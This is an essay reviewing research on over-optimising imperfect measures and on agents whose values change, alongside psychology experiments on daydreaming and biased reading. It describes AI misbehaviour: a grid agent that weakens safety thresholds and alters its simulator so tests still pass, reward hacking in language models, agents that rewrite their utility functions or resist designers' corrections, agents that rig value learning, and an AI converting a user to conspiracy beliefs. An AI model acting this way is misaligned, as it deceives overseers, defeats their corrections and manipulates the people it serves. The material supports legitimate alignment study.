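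Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes a method of choosing, called a quantilizer, that starts from a distribution of options people already trust, such as the things a careful person might do. It ranks these options by how good they look, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one at random from that fraction in proportion to the original probabilities. With q at 1 per cent, it chooses at random from the best-looking hundredth of what the careful person might have done.

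This puts a limit on the harm it can be expected to do. Let p(a) be the probability of option a in the trusted distribution, and let h(a) be the harm the option would cause, which is never negative but which nobody needs to be able to measure. The quantilizer chooses a with probability p(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and with probability zero if it isn't. (An option on the boundary gets something in between.) In every case the probability is at most p(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all the options gives

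expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)h(a).

The sum on the right is the expected harm of an ordinary draw from the trusted distribution, so quantilizing multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/q. The derivation doesn't use the ranking, so the limit holds even if the most harmful options all rank highest.

In the invented case, suppose the judge trusts random draws from the possible worlds. With q at 1 per cent, the top fraction consists of all the sirens and nearly all the acceptable worlds. Her chance of getting a siren is one in a million divided by 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, the same as if she had taken the first world that passed. With q at 0.1 per cent, the chance rises to 0.1 per cent, and with q at one in a million, she would choose only among sirens. Setting q at 50 per cent would be too cautious, because she would hardly ever get a siren but would get an unacceptable world 98 per cent of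 the time.

A similar limit applies to picking the best-looking of n random options. An option can be picked only if it is in the sample, and the chance of that is at most n × p(a), so the expected harm is at most n times that of a single draw. Picking the best-looking of 1,000 worlds therefore carries about the same risk as quantilizing with q at 0.1 per cent.

The limit on harm depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If one ordinary choice in 1,000 is disastrous, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent could still cause a disaster 10 per cent of the time. The limit also applies to only one choice at a time. Someone who makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a 0.01 per cent risk of a siren, has a 63 per cent chance of choosing at least one. Quantilizing every step of a plan is worse, since ten steps with q at 10 per cent could make a harmful plan up to ten billion times as likely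 as it was under the trusted distribution. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution of whole plans. And if the trusted distribution hardly ever produces a good future, finding one requires a q so small that the limit permits almost anything.

Attachment can also affect the trusted distribution. If the distribution models what a careful person would do, and that person has already become attached to one of the options, then even an ordinary draw from it is biased towards that option.

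*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more general result about searching hard with an imperfect measure. It compares an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or its designer's preferences, which is useless but fairly harmless, with a very capable agent that maximises a fixed approximation of those preferences. In one example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is rewarded partly for having few outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

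Under these conditions, the capable agent does catastrophically badly unless its approximation contains a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants. That minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is 1 divided by the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. When that chance is small, the designer must identify many safe outcomes in case the agent can't reach the first few. The main theorem also assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, though a further version allows for groups of similar outcomes.

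Marklund and colleagues think the minimum amount of information is impractically large, and suggest it could run to millions or billions of terabytes. The amount depends on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the safety threshold is 0.5, the corresponding figure for an agent that maximises an unrelated objective is 0.01, and the best chance of reaching any particular outcome is one in a billion. The minimum is then about 2.3 billion bits, or 0.3 gigabytes, which is a lot to tell a machine about one's preferences but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues reach their much larger figure by supposing that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes. Picking out a safe outcome takes that much only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. The researchers also prove that some approximation with very little information can beat uninformed action, provided the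 agent optimises gently and stays close to uninformed behaviour.

### Caring about the result or about the rating

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people shouldn't build agents that search for highly rated plans. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), he imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. The child might care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard. In the second case, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her, and will find better ones as he gets cleverer. Turner argues that an agent designed to find the highest-rated plan has the same reason to look for the rater's mistakes, and that improving the rater doesn't remove it.

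He would prefer an agent that cares about the result and uses its own evaluations as a rough guide, so that it has no motive to look for the plan that would impress it most. For example, a buyer who wants a dry house will pay a surveyor to check whether she is wrong about it, but she may skip the survey if she wants the feeling of having found the perfect house.

One could reply that every agent has to compare plans somehow, and that its comparisons will contain errors whether people call them ratings or values. If it considers enough plans and picks the one it thinks best, the optimizer's curse applies to it too. In Turner's defence, an agent that cares about the result can foresee this and stop searching or get a second opinion, but only if it knows it makes such errors and still wants to correct them. Someone also has to create this agent. Developers commonly train AI systems by rating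 what they do, which could produce a system that cares about the ratings.

Attachment is a difficult case for Turner's preferred agent. The woman who wants the farmhouse cares about living there, not about how anyone rates it. Once she is more impressed by the house than she should be, she may no longer want the second opinion that would protect her.

### Measured over-optimisation of reward models

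Over-optimisation means selecting so hard on an imperfect measure that the selected option does badly on what the measure stood for. Researchers have measured it in language models. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it can predict which answer people would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler method, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

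Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how far this could go before the answers got worse. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences, and optimised answers to score highly with these. The original model gave the answers higher scores at first and lower scores later, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

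Gao and colleagues found formulas for the true score R in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n, R = d(α − βd). For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d). The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes the errors that eventually outweigh it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the score is back at zero, no better than taking a single answer. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

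Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which is true only up to a point. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall, because with errors like those in the calculation about 1,000 futures, a higher apparent value always means a higher true value on average. The researchers thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

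The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true score.

Optimising an imperfect score does not always make the true score rise and then fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions, which best-of-n meets, the true score has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. It may instead rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case where more searching does no harm. In this case the imperfect score is always the true score plus the same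 constant, so it is wrong about every answer but still ranks them all correctly.

Because there is at most one peak, a developer can look for it and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues tested a method for doing so on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a score they had made misleading only for the top 5 per cent. Their method still favours high-scoring answers but doesn't always take the highest. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, it achieved an average true score about 10 per cent higher than best-of-n did. However, they needed a sample of true scores to set it up.

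More data on people's preferences helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a judge of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable improvement by only about 40 per cent. Optimising until K is well above log M risks making the answers worse. The predicted dependence on M fitted the data closely, though a little less so when the judge's choices were noisy, and they have yet to test it with human judges.

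More sophisticated reward models have not removed the problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before giving a score do better on validation tests than those that don't, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers use them to train a language model. Retraining a reward model on fresh human judgements slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

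A result from October 2026 resembles a small-scale marketing world. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on an imperfect score. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. A measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum. These figures describe one trained model, so they don't show how common such collapses are.

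The researchers could detect this decline because they had the correct answers. Gao and colleagues had a similar check, a separate scoring model that did not change however many answers it scored. Someone choosing between futures has no such check, and her judgement may change as she considers them.

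## Theories of agents whose values change with the option they consider

The calculations about searching assumed that the judge's values stay the same while she compares futures. If a future would change her values, she also has to decide which values to judge it by. Suppose the woman considering buying the farmhouse knows in January how she would feel after a year there. By her January values, staying where she is scores 0 and moving scores −5, because of her father. By the values she would have after the year, moving scores +10. She already has the facts, so neither a surveyor nor a gentler search would help her decide which values to use.

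### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience "personally transformative" if it changes what someone values. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew on the Cardiff University blog Open for Debate, gives parenthood and emigration as examples. Some people who were fairly indifferent to raising a child become devoted to it once the child arrives, and research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that emigrants' values move towards those of the society they have joined. The usual way to make a decision is to weigh how likely each result is and how much one values it. This works for deciding whether to take an umbrella, but it doesn't tell a prospective parent whether to use their current values or the ones they would have with a child.

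Pettigrew, who had spent a long time deciding whether to adopt, proposes that a person facing such a choice should think of themselves as a group of selves with different values. The present self happens to be in charge and will soon hand over to another. Because its decisions affect the later selves, it has a duty to give their values some weight, though it may give its own a bit more. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it. Pettigrew doesn't think these duties determine the exact weights.

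If the woman gives her January self and her later self equal weight, moving scores 2.5 and she should go. She should stay only if her January self gets more than two-thirds of the weight. Suppose she also counts an earlier self, who turned down jobs abroad to be near her father and would have scored the move at −10. If that self gets 20 per cent of the weight and the other two get 40 per cent each, moving scores 0.

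This explains how it can be reasonable to have a child one doesn't much want now. It offers less protection against attachment, because the later self's enthusiasm counts no matter what produced it. If living at the farmhouse would make the woman score it at +1,000, her January self would need more than 99.5 per cent of the weight to keep her at home. She could limit every self to the same range of scores, so that a fanatical self counted for no more than a contented one. But she would still weigh a self formed by caring for a child in the same way as one formed by a month of picturing the garden.

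### What a fully informed person would want

She might avoid bargaining between her selves by asking what she would want if she knew everything relevant. Philosophers have often defined a person's good this way. Rosati (1995) finds the first clear statement of the idea in the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, and Rawls and Richard Brandt later developed their own versions. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that Brandt thought a thing was good if it was rational to desire, meaning that one would desire it after what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, a person vividly and repeatedly pictures each of the established facts that could affect their desires.

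Murphy (1999) compares this with Peter Railton's definition, in which a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they looked at their present situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without error. The extra step matters because a woman who knew from experience what every possible home was like might find the farmhouse dull and still think that her January self, being who she was, should want it.

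Both definitions require vivid information, because she can know that her father sometimes falls and hardly be affected by it until she pictures him on the kitchen floor. But Velleman objected that people can represent the same facts in different ways, and that the choice of representation may affect what they want. She could learn the distance to the farmhouse from a map, a film of the drive at night, or a neighbour who enjoys the journey. All three could be accurate and still leave her with different desires. Armstrong's inspector was also picturing things vividly and repeatedly when he fell in love with the siren world.

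The order of the information may matter too, which is part of Rosati's case against these definitions. As a toy example, suppose the woman starts out neutral, with a score of 0 for moving. A vivid account of the garden moves her halfway from her current score towards +10, and a vivid account of her father's illness moves her halfway towards −10. If she hears about the garden first, her score rises to 5 and then falls to −2.5, so she stays. If she hears about her father first, it falls to −5 and then rises to 2.5, so she goes. If she keeps hearing the two accounts alternately, her score never settles, but ends up swinging between about +3.3 after the account of the garden and −3.3 after the account of her father.

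The result depends on how she takes in information. If she averaged everything she had heard, the order would stop mattering and her score would settle near 0. A defender of the definition could say that an ideal person would average in this way, but then the definition needs a theory of how to respond to information as well as the information itself.

Loeb (1995) argues that the whole approach should be abandoned, in part because it treats a question about reasons as a question about what the information would cause someone to want. By that test, a film of the garden that only makes the woman care less about her father's illness counts for as much as one that answers her objection.

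Anyone who keeps the definition must choose a procedure for turning an ordinary person into an ideal one, and different procedures can produce people with different values. The woman might spend a year at the farmhouse and then a year nursing her father, or do these in the reverse order. She might think alone, argue with friends, or take a vote among a thousand copies of herself. Requiring full information doesn't settle the choice, since all of these procedures could include it. A mind that could hold every relevant fact might also be so unlike hers that she had little reason to trust its tastes.

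She could choose the procedure by her present standards, but she may be torn about those too, and if she is already attached, she may prefer a procedure that lets her keep the house. Using the standards of the person the procedure produces is worse, because that test is self-referential in the same way as Armstrong's stopping rule, and even successful brainwashing would pass it.

The procedures may all give the same answer, in which case she needn't choose between them. Even partial agreement would be useful, for example if their answers differed about the farmhouse but all ruled out leaving her father without care. Where the answers differ, she can't find the right procedure by looking harder for what she would ideally want, because each procedure gives a different answer to that question. She has to decide which one to trust using the values she has now.

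### Agents that judge by present or later values

The designer of an artificial agent can specify which values it uses to judge the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three agents that can rewrite their own utility functions. The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. The realistic agent judges the whole future by its present utility function and accounts for the fact that a changed version of itself would act differently. The ignorant agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if it would keep acting as it does now.

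Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is supposed to care about winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so a score of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. Suppose also that the agent scores 0.3 a step by playing properly, and would score 0.05 a step if it stopped caring about chess and moved carelessly.

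| Agent | Value it expects if it leaves itself alone | Value it expects if it rewrites itself | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 3 | 10 | Rewrites itself |
| Realistic | 3 | 0.5 | Leaves itself alone |
| Ignorant | 3 | 3 | Either, since it sees no difference |

Everitt and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, adopting a utility function that every outcome satisfies is always an optimal choice. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may change by accident and behave badly afterwards. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only changes that are harmless by its original values. The researchers measured success by those original values, which they acknowledge makes the realistic agent's good performance nearly true by definition.

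In the farmhouse case, the hedonistic agent moves because +10 is more than 0, while the realistic agent stays because −5 is less than 0. The realistic agent would also turn down parenthood if it didn't want a child now, however happy it expected to be as a parent. Judging by present values prevents welcome changes as well as harmful ones, a problem that Pettigrew's weighing of selves avoids.

### When looking can change the judge

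The realistic agent's choice was easy because it faced a finished option with known scores. In practice the woman would visit the house before deciding, and the visit might change what she wants. Suppose that it has a 90 per cent chance of giving her information worth 1 by her January values. There is a 10 per cent chance that it captures her, meaning that she comes to want the house so much that she moves there whatever she has learned. Moving would cost her 5 by her January values, so the visit is worth

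0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4,

and she should go. If moving would cost her 20, the visit is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and she should stay at home.

The ignorant agent has the same January values but would visit in both cases. It assumes it can still say no afterwards, so it expects information worth 1 and no risk, even if the future would mean a loss of 2,000. The hedonistic agent thinks the visit is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9, because it counts being captured as good luck. Judging by present values therefore protects only an agent that foresees what looking may do to it. The people Armstrong described, who are sure they would never fall for a siren world, are in the ignorant agent's position if they are wrong.

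How much foresight she needs depends on the stakes. If moving would leave her worse off by 5, the visit is worthwhile as long as the chance of capture is below one in six. If it would leave her worse off by 20, the chance must be below one in 21, and she would have to judge her own character very precisely to know that it was. Repeated visits are harder to justify, because each is likely to teach her less than the last. If a second visit offered information worth only 0.3, with the same 10 per cent risk of losing 5, it would be worth 0.27 − 0.5 = −0.23. She could lower the risk by binding herself in advance, but only if she saw the need to.

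The theorems don't directly cover this kind of case because they assume that the agent knows which of its actions will change it and how. Everitt and colleagues name relaxing that assumption as an important next step. People rarely set out to become attached to something, but some who go to look at houses, for example, come home wanting one.

If the woman is captured, wanting the farmhouse becomes one of her present values, so judging by her present values now protects that desire. Everitt and colleagues observe that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. An agent meant to go on learning its values may even modify itself to stop learning. This provides a mechanism for Armstrong's claim that lost values seldom return. The mechanism is strong in an agent that plans everything around its current values, and probably weaker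 in people, who guard their values much less carefully.

### Steering the process that sets one's values

An agent that is still learning what to value may be able to manipulate the process that selects its values. Armstrong (2015) called this "motivated value selection" in a paper of that name. He wrote that the problem has a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to different utility functions. Such an agent can treat its proper values as an unknown fact, which it can't change by choosing how to investigate it. But he thought this solution might be too restrictive, since nobody yet knew how to build a general agent of that kind.

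In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) describes motivated value selection as one case of inconsistency between an agent's utility function and the way its designers defined that function. For the related problem of an AI that corrupts the people whose values it is meant to serve, he proposes having people at one time judge outcomes at another. If the judges live before the outcome, the AI gains nothing by changing the people who will live with it. Someone must still decide which time the judges should come from.

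Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) stated the problem more exactly in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In their example, a child asks one parent which career to value and treats the answer as final. The child will earn a reward of 10 if they come to value banking and 1 if they come to value medicine, because banking is easier to succeed in.

If the parents agree with each other and the child doesn't know what they think, asking either one reveals their shared opinion. This learning process is uninfluenceable because the values the child learns depend only on facts about the world, not on the child's actions. If the child knows that the mother will say banking and the father will say medicine, the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. That process is riggable because the child's actions can shift the expected result.

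In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child can't make banking a more likely answer, since the chance is 50 per cent with either parent, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the answer.

An agent can have reason to accept a loss in order to rig what it learns to value. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the score by one point whichever career the child ends up valuing. A child who knows what both parents will say still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. Yet someone who values banking would score asking the father at 10 and asking the mother at 9, and someone who values medicine would score them at 1 and 0. By both sets of values, asking the mother is a certain loss. Armstrong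 and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts such a loss, while a riggable process always leads to one under some relabelling of the reward functions.

They also simulated the example on a small grid, with a pile of money at one side and a stethoscope at the other. In one version both parents would say medicine, and the agent behaved as if it knew this. It went straight for the money without asking either of them, because an agent that hadn't asked counted as half wanting each career. It earned 4.9 by its own reckoning, but −0.1 by the values it would have learned from either parent. An agent that acted on the answer it would have got earned 0.9 by those values. A buyer who puts off ringing her father until she has signed the contract does something similar.

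The agent that did better used a counterfactual rule, which Armstrong and colleagues show can make any learning process uninfluenceable. They compare it to telling an agent to maximise whatever reward would have been written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but this gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there. Under a similar rule, the woman would use the standards she would have had in April if she had never seen the farmhouse. She could still learn about the nurse and the train by visiting, but the visit could not change what counted as a good enough answer to her objection.

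People can't reliably apply such a rule to themselves, and it is also hard to build into a machine. The machine's designers have to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to correct an agent's values as they go therefore have to give up some of this protection.

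Rigging also differs from attachment in its motive. The child steers towards banking because that ambition is easier to satisfy. The woman needn't be trying to make her values easier to satisfy, and she may find it harder to be happy in a farmhouse with an old boiler than in her flat. An agent can become attached without wanting to change its values, so removing the incentive to rig might not prevent attachment.

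### Serving people whose preferences change

The same difficulty arises for an AI system that is supposed to serve someone whose preferences it can change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this by using a separate reward function for each state of mind the person could be in, instead of the usual single one. A state of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have.

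In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first showing at −100 but, once changed, scores each later one at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores at each step, and leaving him alone scores 0, then the total for showing him conspiracy theories is 0 after two steps and positive from the third onwards. The AI therefore converts him, against his original wishes. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the change, an AI that adds up satisfaction in this way and plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change.

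Using Bob's initial preferences would prevent this but cause other problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to recover. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this initial ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, scoring each further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him.

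Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for whose judgement the AI should serve.

| Whose judgement the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI benefits from making the person easier to please. |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves of it afterwards. |
| The person's at the start | Early mistakes become permanent, and the later person may be miserable. |
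| The person's at each moment as it would have been without the AI | The AI can't help the person improve on that course, and may still push them away from it. |
| The person's at each moment, with a ban on altering how their preferences would naturally develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing. |
| The person's immediate reaction to the next step only | The AI may offer clickbait, and can't carry out longer plans. |
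| One reward function singled out as correct | Somebody has to single it out, and serving it may still change the person into someone who rejects it. |
| Every reward function the person could have | Doing nothing may be the only option that none of them rejects. |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to serving the person's judgement at each moment. The usual method of training language models on human ratings is closer to serving the person's judgement at the end, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

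Carroll and colleagues devised the last rule in the table themselves. It allows an AI to act only if every reward function the person could come to have scores the result at least as highly as the result of the AI doing nothing. From the permitted courses of action, the AI then chooses one for which no permitted alternative scores higher by one of these reward functions without scoring lower by another. The rule excludes the woman's move because her January values score it at −5. But if moving with a good nurse for her father, and with summers together at the farmhouse, scored +1 by her January values and +12 by her later ones, the rule would permit it, and she would also have answered her objection.

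The rule becomes stricter the more people she could become. If she could also become someone who can't bear the countryside, that possible self has a veto too. In Bob's case, the rule leaves nothing the AI may do. Carroll and colleagues say this may be a reason to ask whether to build the system at all.

They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome. Suppose Bob is recovering from an operation and the AI can urge him to do exercises, which he would score at −100 the first time and at +100 once he had got used to them. The scores alone therefore can't show whether an influence is legitimate, and someone who wants the AI to do more than the unanimous rule allows must judge that on other grounds.

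These examples are deliberately simple. They prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people, whose reward functions nobody knows. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

Their model also cannot directly represent what someone thinks about how their values change. Each reward function scores what the AI does and what happens as a result, but none can score the change from one set of values to another. The woman might strongly object to coming to love the farmhouse through a month of daydreaming, but not through looking after it for a friend, even if she ended up with the same values either way.

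## Experiments on people who imagine or plan a wanted future

The woman who wants the farmhouse is invented, so her story shows only that someone could conceivably picture a house, come to want it and give less weight to her father's illness. Psychologists have tested parts of this sequence on real people, using shoes, holidays, shares and day care. Each experiment covers one or two steps, and none follows a person from first imagining a future to dropping an objection to it.

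### From picturing something to wanting it

In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter had some people imagine the benefits of cable television and gave others a packet of information about it. Those who had imagined the benefits were more likely to request a free week's trial and eventually to subscribe. The result is useful because it concerns real purchases, made some time after people had imagined having cable. But we can't tell from it why they subscribed. Picturing an evening in front of the television may have helped some people realize they would enjoy it, which is a good reason to subscribe, while others may have subscribed even though they still thought cable was too expensive.

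Imagination can also make people more cautious. Three years later, Gregory, Burroughs and Ainslie had people imagine being in a car accident. Callers posing as a consumer group then telephoned them, and they agreed more strongly with statements about traffic safety than people who had imagined something unrelated. Vivid imagining doesn't always favour the future a person wants. The woman could picture her father's falls as often as she pictures the garden, but the garden is much more pleasant to think about.

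Carmon, Wertenbroch and Zeelenberg (2003) proposed in *Option Attachment* that people who think closely about an option begin to feel as if they already own it, so turning it down feels like losing something. They tested this in nine experiments. In one, volunteers read about two diners who think hard about whether to have ice cream or chocolate cake, and both order the ice cream. One diner has had the desserts in front of her on a tray during the main course, while the other has seen them only on the menu. In another experiment, two women choose a holiday in Paris over one in Rio, one after picturing both cities for two months and the other after picturing them for two days.

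The volunteers rated how attached each character was to the option she gave up, how bad she would feel about it, and whether it would seem more or less attractive right after the choice. They thought the character who had seen the real desserts, or had daydreamed for longer, would be more attached. Carmon and colleagues report that greater attachment went with more discomfort after the choice and a more attractive rejected option across the nine experiments. Two of the experiments involved real choices, but in the other seven the volunteers were only guessing how somebody else would feel.

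Attachment here means a feeling of ownership, which people can have towards an option while still judging it as fairly as before. They can also feel attached to several options at once. If the woman spent a month picturing both the garden and Sunday lunches with her father, she might find it painful to give up either. But most people don't imagine their options so equally, and someone who pictures only the house will feel a loss only if she gives up the house.

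### What people choose to read after a daydream

Someone who is enjoying a daydream has a reason to avoid facts that would spoil it. Psychologists already knew that people who have decided to do something prefer to read about its advantages, a tendency called selective exposure, while people who are still seriously weighing a decision look at both sides more evenly. In *Wishful Information Preference*, Kappes and Oettingen (2012) studied an earlier stage, when people are only daydreaming. Each of their three experiments compared people who pictured an idealised future with people who pictured the same future while questioning whether it would be so good.

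The researchers began with 77 female American students, aged 17 to 23. All of them spent three minutes imagining a beautiful pair of high-heeled shoes and writing down positive thoughts about wearing them. For the next three minutes, 38 of the women imagined how good they looked and how much everyone admired them. The other 39 answered skeptical questions, such as whether the shoes were really as cool as they had thought, and wrote down negative thoughts.

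All the women then browsed a website about the health effects of five items of clothing, supposedly to comment on how clear it was. Each item had one page on its benefits and one on its harms. The benefits page for heels mentioned better calf muscle tone, for example, while the harms page listed corns, calluses and bunions. The women had to visit every page, and the computer secretly recorded how long they spent on each.

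Women who had idealised the shoes spent an average of 3.9 seconds longer on the benefits of heels than on the harms, while those who had questioned them spent 3.8 seconds less on the benefits than on the harms. If the instructions had no effect, a gap at least as large as this 7.7-second one would appear about 7 per cent of the time (p = .068). Psychologists usually want a figure below 5 per cent. Reading times also varied widely among the women, and the gap was less than half a standard deviation. The instructions had no clear effect on how the women read about the other four items.

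The effect seemed to depend on how often a woman expected to wear heels in the coming year. It was clear among those who expected to wear them relatively seldom (p = .01) and absent among those who expected to wear them often, but the evidence for this difference was marginal (p = .075). "Seldom" here is relative to the average student's expectation of about once a week, and the figure Kappes and Oettingen used to represent low intention works out to nearly three times a month.

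The stock market experiment had 207 participants, recruited online and mostly from outside the United States. All were invited to play a month-long share-trading game with a prize of a $200 gift certificate. Some then imagined that they had invested very successfully and could travel, shop and live without thinking about cost. The rest imagined investing but asked themselves whether they would succeed. Finally, everyone ranked six articles by how much they wanted to read them. One celebrated the lives of rich investors, one warned that wealth doesn't necessarily bring happiness, and the other four offered useful information.

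People who had pictured certain success ranked the celebratory article 0.29 places above the warning on average, and those who had questioned their success ranked it 0.42 places below (p = .04). The difference came from the 50 or so people who had declined to play the game (p = .007). Among those who had agreed to play, the two kinds of daydream led to similar rankings. Kappes and Oettingen found no sign that the effect among those who declined depended on how likely these people thought they were to invest one day. They suggest that a daydream may influence someone who passes up one opportunity even if that person seriously means to take another later.

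In the third experiment, 188 Americans chose the trips they would most and least like to take from a list of 12 destinations, including Maui and Mogadishu. They chose only trips they were unlikely to take in the coming year. Each then imagined one of the two, either as wonderful from start to finish or with questions about whether everything would go smoothly. They could then choose one traveller's review to read, rated one to five stars.

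Of the people who imagined the trip they wanted, those who had idealised it chose reviews averaging 4.20 stars, and those who had questioned it chose reviews averaging 3.57 (p = .04). For the unwanted trip, the averages were 2.85 and 3.07, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that idealising a future affects what people read only if they find that future attractive, though the test of whether the effect differed between the two trips was again marginal (p = .06).

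It is encouraging that the three experiments found effects in the same direction on three quite different subjects. But many of the important comparisons had p-values close to 0.05, some above it and some below. In all three experiments, Kappes and Oettingen also compared idealised daydreams only with questioning ones, and had no group that imagined nothing in particular. This makes it hard to tell how much of the difference arose because idealising drew people towards good news and how much because questioning drew them towards bad news. For example, the students who questioned the shoes had just spent three minutes writing down what might be wrong with them, which may have made them more interested in bad news.

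In the stock-market experiment, people who had imagined success as certain also rated it as more desirable than those who had questioned it (5.84 against 5.39 out of 7, p = .04). This is some evidence that picturing a future in ideal terms makes people want it a little more. The effect on their choice of articles remained after Kappes and Oettingen adjusted for desirability and mood, so a daydream may bias what people read without first making them want the future more. But they measured desirability with a single question, after participants had ranked the articles, so some of the effect could still come from wanting.

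If the findings are right, daydreaming does much of its harm early. The woman would be most at risk while idly looking at pictures of farmhouses she had no intention of buying. By the time she considered one seriously, she might know a lot about kitchen gardens and very little about winter roads. She could then weigh everything she knew fairly and still make a bad decision. This would explain how someone fails to form an objection better than how they lose one they already have. The women in the first experiment had to open the page about bunions, and Kappes and Oettingen did not measure whether they believed what they read there or minded it any less.

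### When a plan conflicts with a belief

*Wishful Thinking* (Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross, 2011) reports the closest test of whether people drop an existing objection to something they plan to do. The researchers used a survey to find 36 people who thought they would very likely become parents and believed that home care was better for children than day care. Half intended to use only home care. The other half intended to use day care, so they had an objection to their own plan.

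At first, both groups rated home care as superior, and by almost the same amount. On a scale from 1 (day care far superior) to 9 (home care far superior), those who planned to use day care averaged 7.72 and those who planned to use home care averaged 7.89.

Everyone then read descriptions of two fictional studies that reached opposite conclusions. In one, researchers had assigned children at random to day care or home care. In the other, they had compared children in day care with children at home who were statistically matched on relevant characteristics. For half of the readers, the randomised study favoured day care and the matched study favoured home care. The rest read the same descriptions with the results swapped. The readers said which method was more valid, listed the strengths and weaknesses of each, and rated how convincing each study was. Bastardi and colleagues combined these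 answers into a single score for how favourably each reader judged the matched study compared with the randomised one.

Those who planned to use day care gave the matched study an average score of 0.55 when it favoured day care and −0.14 when it favoured home care (p = .01). Those who planned to use home care tended to score it higher when it favoured home care (0.02) than when it favoured day care (−0.43), but this difference might have been due to chance (p = .10).

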